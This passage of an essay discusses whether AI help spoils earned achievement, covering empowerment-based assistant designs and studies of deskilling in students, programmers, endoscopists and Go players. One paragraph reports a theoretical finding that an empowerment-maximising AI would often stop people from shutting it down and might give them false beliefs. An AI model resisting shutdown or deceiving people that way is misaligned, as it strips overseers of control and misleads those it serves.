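A superintelligence that kept its distance and helped only on request would avoid some of these problems, but it would still be subject to Yudkowsky's law that such shortcuts spoil a challenge even for people who refuse them. His example, in the December 2008 post "Harmful Options", is a computer game with a corridor, always visible from the corner of your eye, that bypasses every enemy and leads straight to the goal with all the treasure. A player of *Skyrim*, a fantasy game whose difficulty can be lowered at any time, described a similar temptation. He found the hard setting more satisfying, but was tempted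 to turn it down after every bad fight.

An AI can't respect people's own strength just by letting them refuse its help. It may have to avoid offering the help at all, which means making a choice for them.

### Who is left to fail

Restraint has greater drawbacks than the money example suggests. The unconditional million dollars protects you from poverty and lets you keep everything you earn, so your work can still matter without anyone having to suffer. Other goods, such as a climber's survival, can't be divided into a guaranteed part and an earned part. If an AI catches every climber who falls, their survival no longer depends on their care or skill.

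In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky proposes keeping penalties but making them proportionate. Touching a hot stove might still give you a blister, but a two-second lapse of attention shouldn't put you in a wheelchair for life. Pain might exist, but not endless, pointless pain. This is a sensible compromise. It makes outcomes depend less on people's choices where the stakes are highest, but people lose very little of value when carelessness can no longer disable them for life.

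A stable set of rules doesn't settle who decides what the rules should be. One reader of *Free to Optimize* asked whether the AI would let him kill himself. He also wanted to be able to drop out now and then and rest somewhere easier, since people can despair. Above all, he wanted to make fundamental choices rather than choices within a scheme the AI had devised. Even good rules are chosen by whoever writes them, and keeping them stable makes it harder for the people living under them to change their minds.

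When another reader asked who may remove people's choices, Yudkowsky answered that adults are very rarely justified in doing this to other adults who haven't chosen to trust them. Parents are an exception, because they know far more than their children and have strong reasons to care about them. A benevolent superintelligence would know far more than any parent, so the same reasoning could easily justify it in routinely overriding adults' choices. The safest way to prevent this is probably to let people revise the rules collectively and let individuals choose gentler ones for themselves. Letting individuals choose gentler rules conflicts with "Harmful Options", because everyone facing a challenge could see an easier way out. That seems acceptable, since slightly spoiling a challenge is better than trapping someone in a life they can't bear.

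### Measuring empowerment

Yudkowsky didn't say how to write any of this into an AI. A measure that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005 comes close to one part of it. They called it empowerment, and Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, give the definition as

*C* = max *I*(*A*; *S*),

where *A* is the person's actions, *S* is the state of the world some steps later, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing the actions. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *S*) is the number of bits that knowing the actions tells you about the later state.

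The four rows of the table can serve as four levels of effort. With the unconditional gift, they lead to four different totals, so if you choose each level equally often, your choice carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about your wealth. With the AI that tops you up, every level leads to the same total, so your choice carries 0 bits. The AI with the exact target also scores 0, so the measure distinguishes the two AIs in the bottom row, which a goal about final wealth could not do.

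However, empowerment counts distinguishable outcomes and ignores how far apart they are. An AI that paid you one extra cent for each level of effort would also score 2 bits. So would an AI that randomly assigned the four totals to the four levels of effort, kept that assignment fixed, and never told you what it was. The score also depends on what counts as the state. If the state includes how you spent your year, the topping-up AI scores 2 bits too. Empowerment measures whether outcomes depend on people's choices, but not whether people understand the connection, which Yudkowsky also requires.

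### Training assistants to empower people

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) trained an assistant to increase a person's "effective empowerment", the influence their actions have, given how they actually behave, without needing to guess what the person wanted. In a cramped kitchen layout of the cooking game Overcooked, simulated cooks and this assistant together scored about 91, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 39 when it tried to infer the cook's goal. The researchers warned that empowerment can conflict with what people want. Having a child leaves a couple with fewer places to go on vacation, but nobody wants an AI to discourage them from having one for that reason.

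Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to programming. They used a language model to estimate how predictable each stretch of a program was, then trained the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer would have a real decision to make. Eighteen people compared it with an ordinary model limited to short suggestions, and 78% expected to enjoy the empowering assistant more. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the ordinary model, and its suggestions were roughly half as long. People accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the ordinary model's.

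This design is attractive, and stopping at decisions is close to what Yudkowsky asked for. But each person used each assistant for only 15 minutes on a competition-style problem, and the study measured what they liked and accepted, not whether they became better programmers.

Users' approval of an assistant is only weak evidence that it leaves them in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. A company that trained its models to maximize ratings could unintentionally increase that potential.

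Empowering one person can also disempower someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, built small grid worlds in which an assistant moved boxes for a user while a bystander pursued their own goals. They generated 400 layouts, and counted the bystander as disempowered if they had less influence over their future than when the assistant acted at random. This happened in 27% to 56% of layouts when the assistant maximized the user's empowerment, depending on what the assistant could do. It happened in 49% to 96% when the assistant inferred the user's goal and pursued that.

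Nobody had told the assistant to harm the bystander. In some layouts it stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach, and in others it left them trapped in a corner because freeing them did nothing for the user. The 96% figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three turns. When Yang and colleagues rewarded the assistant for both people's empowerment, the bystander gained in 52% of the layouts where they had previously lost out, but the user reached fewer goals. These are simulated agents on a five-by-five grid, so the percentages are weak evidence of what would happen in offices or cities. But the mechanism is familiar from office life, where a colleague's assistant can book every meeting room and leave none for anyone else.

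In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) try to account for many people at once. They measure a person's power by how many possible goals the person could attain, and how reliably, allowing for mistakes and limited knowledge. Someone who can bring about any one of *k* goals for certain has log₂ *k* bits of power. They then combine people's scores, giving the most weight to those with the least power.

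Their analysis, which is still only theoretical, gives another reason for Yudkowsky's stable rules. An AI with this objective would make binding commitments about its future behaviour where it could, because people can plan better when they know how it will react. It would also keep menus to a manageable length and sometimes ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible. But it would often prevent people from destroying it, since they would lose its help for good, and it might give them false beliefs about one another if that made cooperation easier. It also wouldn't automatically make people less dependent. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it could break down at any time, which would give it a reason to leave people able to manage without it.

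None of these objectives involves asking people which parts of their lives they want to keep for themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people's willingness to hand over a task depended partly on how much they valued taking part in it, along with trust and money. People also distinguished between letting an AI do the work and letting it make the important decisions. The study recommends that users set these boundaries themselves, so that someone could keep cooking dinner but leave their taxes to an AI.

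*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Anthropic uses the document in training, and acknowledges that the models may not always live up to it. The document mostly explains its reasons and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases, so it relies more on judgment than Yudkowsky's gravity-like rules would. A model that uses judgment can help a student learn and simply fill in a form for a tired parent, but both will find it harder to predict. When aims conflict, Claude should generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This helps keep the future dependent on what people collectively decide, though a person could still leave every decision in their own life to a well-supervised AI.

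## What happens to skill and motivation when AI does the work?

Part of Yudkowsky's worry is a prediction that people who can always count on help will stop trying and end up weaker. In 2009 he had only examples like trust funds to support this, but researchers can now test it by giving people an AI assistant, taking it away and seeing how they manage. Such experiments can show whether help weakens people, but they can't show that earned achievement is valuable in itself, because someone who cares only about results could accept that skills decline but say this matters only when the AI is missing or wrong.

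### Learning with an assistant

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students that compared two mathematics assistants built on GPT-4. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor had instructions meant to protect learning and gave hints without revealing the answer. During practice, GPT Base raised students' grades by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. After the researchers removed the assistants, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than students who had never had an assistant. GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm.

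Bastani and colleagues think that students used GPT Base as a crutch. Students who used the tutor more than doubled their grades in practice but afterwards did only about as well as students who had had no AI, so how well people do with help is a poor guide to what they have learned.

Working adults can lose out in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library new to all of them. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, but all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The gap in quiz scores was widest on debugging questions, probably because the people without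 AI made more errors and had to fix them.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the participants' screens, and sorted most of the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find or check for errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
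| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own way of working, those who asked questions may simply have been keener to learn. Still, the two people who scored 86% let the AI write code much as the full delegators did, then made sure they understood it. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents, because people who don't have to compose questions will think even less about the task.

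Their pilot studies also happened to produce some evidence for Yudkowsky's law about harmful options. In the first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the next, despite stricter warnings. They were trying to finish a paid task, not to enjoy a challenge, but some evidently found the easier option hard to ignore.

Other experiments found no harm. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners wrote programs with the help of Codex, an early code generator, and then modified code by hand. Their programs were about 1.8 times as correct as those of beginners without Codex. When they later worked without it, they did about as well as the others, and a week later they did slightly better, though that difference could be due to chance. The modification tasks may explain the lack of harm,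 since it is hard to change a program without understanding some of it.

AI can also teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports that, in an experiment with 274 people, those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, while those who received none improved by 1.85%. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* examined a mentoring programme for disadvantaged students and found that an AI could help them manage their own learning when its rules forbade it to give answers and made it focus on strategy and reflection.

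The design of the help seems to matter more than the amount, because GPT Tutor improved students' practice grades far more than GPT Base did but harmed them less.

Most of these experiments were short. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Skill grew more slowly among ordinary users whose practice records had stronger signs of AI use, but this pattern did not appear among users who had made the rosters of elite contests. Among newer users who reached one of those contests, those whose practice shifted more towards AI-style patterns tended to perform better when working without AI. The study's explanation is that contests which ban AI select for people who use it to supplement practice rather than replace it. If so, the elite programmers show that skill can grow alongside AI use, but their results are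 a poor guide to what will happen to everyone else.

Nobody knows yet how common either outcome is. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), experiments can measure what people learn, but not at the scale at which people now use AI. Usage records cover that scale, but they show what people did with AI, not what they could do without it.

### Losing a skill you already have

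Help might also erode skills people have long had. Endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, are a good test case because clinics record how often they find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI to point out possible growths. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others.

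The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, on days without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove the drop.

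But this was a before-and-after comparison, and other things could have changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, suggests that the season or the mix of patients may have differed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone. The endoscopists found just as many advanced adenomas per patient as before, so whatever they missed was mostly less serious.

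A Norwegian trial found that doctors were not significantly worse at finding polyps after using AI than before. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often each doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Among the six experienced doctors, it changed little, from 28.3% to 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

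Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so they don't come from rival camps. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so deskilling may be real but wear off after doctors stop using AI. That is plausible, but the two studies also counted different things. If a doctor had started to overlook very small growths, the decline would show up only in the Polish figures. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest decline. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the result for the experienced doctors is compatible with a drop of up to a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp.

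Pedersen and colleagues also describe a study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline in the three years after AI was introduced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about that study, called this a reassuring signal, although three years of extra practice could easily hide a small loss. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it, but they studied only six people. The Polish result is a reasonable warning, but one such study is not enough to establish that experienced people generally get worse at their jobs by working with AI.

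### Going back to working alone

People might keep a skill but lose interest in using it, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture of the child with the trust fund. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments in which 3,562 participants did short office tasks, such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while others did both alone.

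ChatGPT improved people's work, but the improvement didn't carry over to the next task. Dataconomy's *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring* (2025) reports that in some cases, people who had used ChatGPT did slightly worse on the next task than people who never had. Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT users' intrinsic motivation (their interest in the work and enjoyment of it) fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%.

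They also felt more in control once the AI was gone, even though they enjoyed the work less. The most likely reason they enjoyed it less is that writing an email is duller when you have just watched a machine write something similar in seconds. If so, the effect may fade after a day or two. The participants were also doing small tasks that the researchers had picked, so we can't safely conclude that a keen gardener with a robot would lose interest in gardening. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers reported high enjoyment whether or not they had AI, though none of them had to go back to working without it.

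Which part of the job people give up also seems to matter. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* found that a passive role in the early, creative stage of writing could lower both people's satisfaction and the quality of their work, and that better writers might suffer more from being left out. This gives some support to the design of Ellis and colleagues' programming assistant, which leaves the decisions to its user.

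### Go and chess

Board games are the longest-running test of what people do after machines surpass them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now beat any grandmaster. Yet huge numbers of people still play chess, and far more of them follow human championships than watch programs play each other.

In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The players' decisions improved markedly after such programs appeared, and they tried new moves more often. Some of the improvement may come from memorized openings, but the players had to choose their moves without a program's help, so they had learned at least something from the programs.

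Professional Go players got stronger with AI while Bastani's students got weaker, even though both eventually had to perform without it. The professionals improved because they had already spent years learning to study, and their living depended on how well they played alone. They could also compare a program's move with one they had thought of themselves, whereas a student who asks for the answer straight away has nothing to compare it with.

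Chess and Go are also unusually well protected from AI, because their rules already forbade outside help and nobody needs the winning moves for anything else. Lee still retired in 2019, explaining that even if he became the best player, there was an opponent he could not defeat. Some dedicated players can lose their motivation even when the game itself does well.

### When AI gets there first

In the autumn of 2026, AI reached goals that people had worked towards for years. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) describes this happening in historical codebreaking, which until then only scholars and dedicated hobbyists had done. Carter Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. He needed to learn very little about codebreaking or the period, yet he felt "an unbelievable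 sense of satisfaction and excitement" at the result.

Satoshi Tomokiyo, a patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, checked Church's solution. AI had solved most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September. He was excited to see old problems solved, but had mixed feelings because the AI had apparently done it so easily. A fellow codebreaker told him, "I feel useless."

Church's delight counts against the view that people can't enjoy what they haven't earned. On Bradford's account, his achievement was small because the AI did most of the difficult part, but he doesn't seem to have minded. The people who did mind had spent years developing the skill. They may miss the work, being first, or being needed, but we can't tell which from a few remarks to a reporter.

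Historians have less reason to regret letting AI transcribe documents, because the work they care about is learning what the documents contain. At Notre Dame in Paris, an AI transcribed 14,600 pages of medieval Latin records. The historian Julie Claustre estimates that this would have taken several decades by hand, and she says it also made new kinds of research possible.

Mathematicians had a bigger shock on 6 October, when OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her, and that their nine-year-old son taunted her that a robot had solved her problem. Aaronson guesses that she was feeling every emotion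 at once. As consolations, he mentions that she had always believed the conjecture was true, when many colleagues doubted it, and that everyone else in the field was now in the same position.

Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help, and its central construction struck her as "alien craziness". But she could also imagine mathematics being heavenly for people with vision and creative ideas, with AI helping them check and carry out those ideas.

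A group calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release because mathematicians hadn't asked for the work. Aaronson thinks it untenable to ask companies not to spoil mathematicians' fun, because anyone may try an open problem, a ban would be unenforceable, and the complaint gives no reason why holding back would benefit the public. He is right, for the same reason that Yudkowsky's researcher should take the alien's cure. But the loss is real, and Aaronson feels it himself. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Aaronson, who doesn't much like alcohol, titled his post about it *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

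When OpenAI released its 372 results, hardly anyone understood any of the proofs, so mathematicians still had to work to understand them. "Joy in Discovery" doesn't require being first, so by its standard that work could be as satisfying as the original research, though it won't do as much for a mathematician's career. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a different proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a more natural construction, and she is free to look for it.
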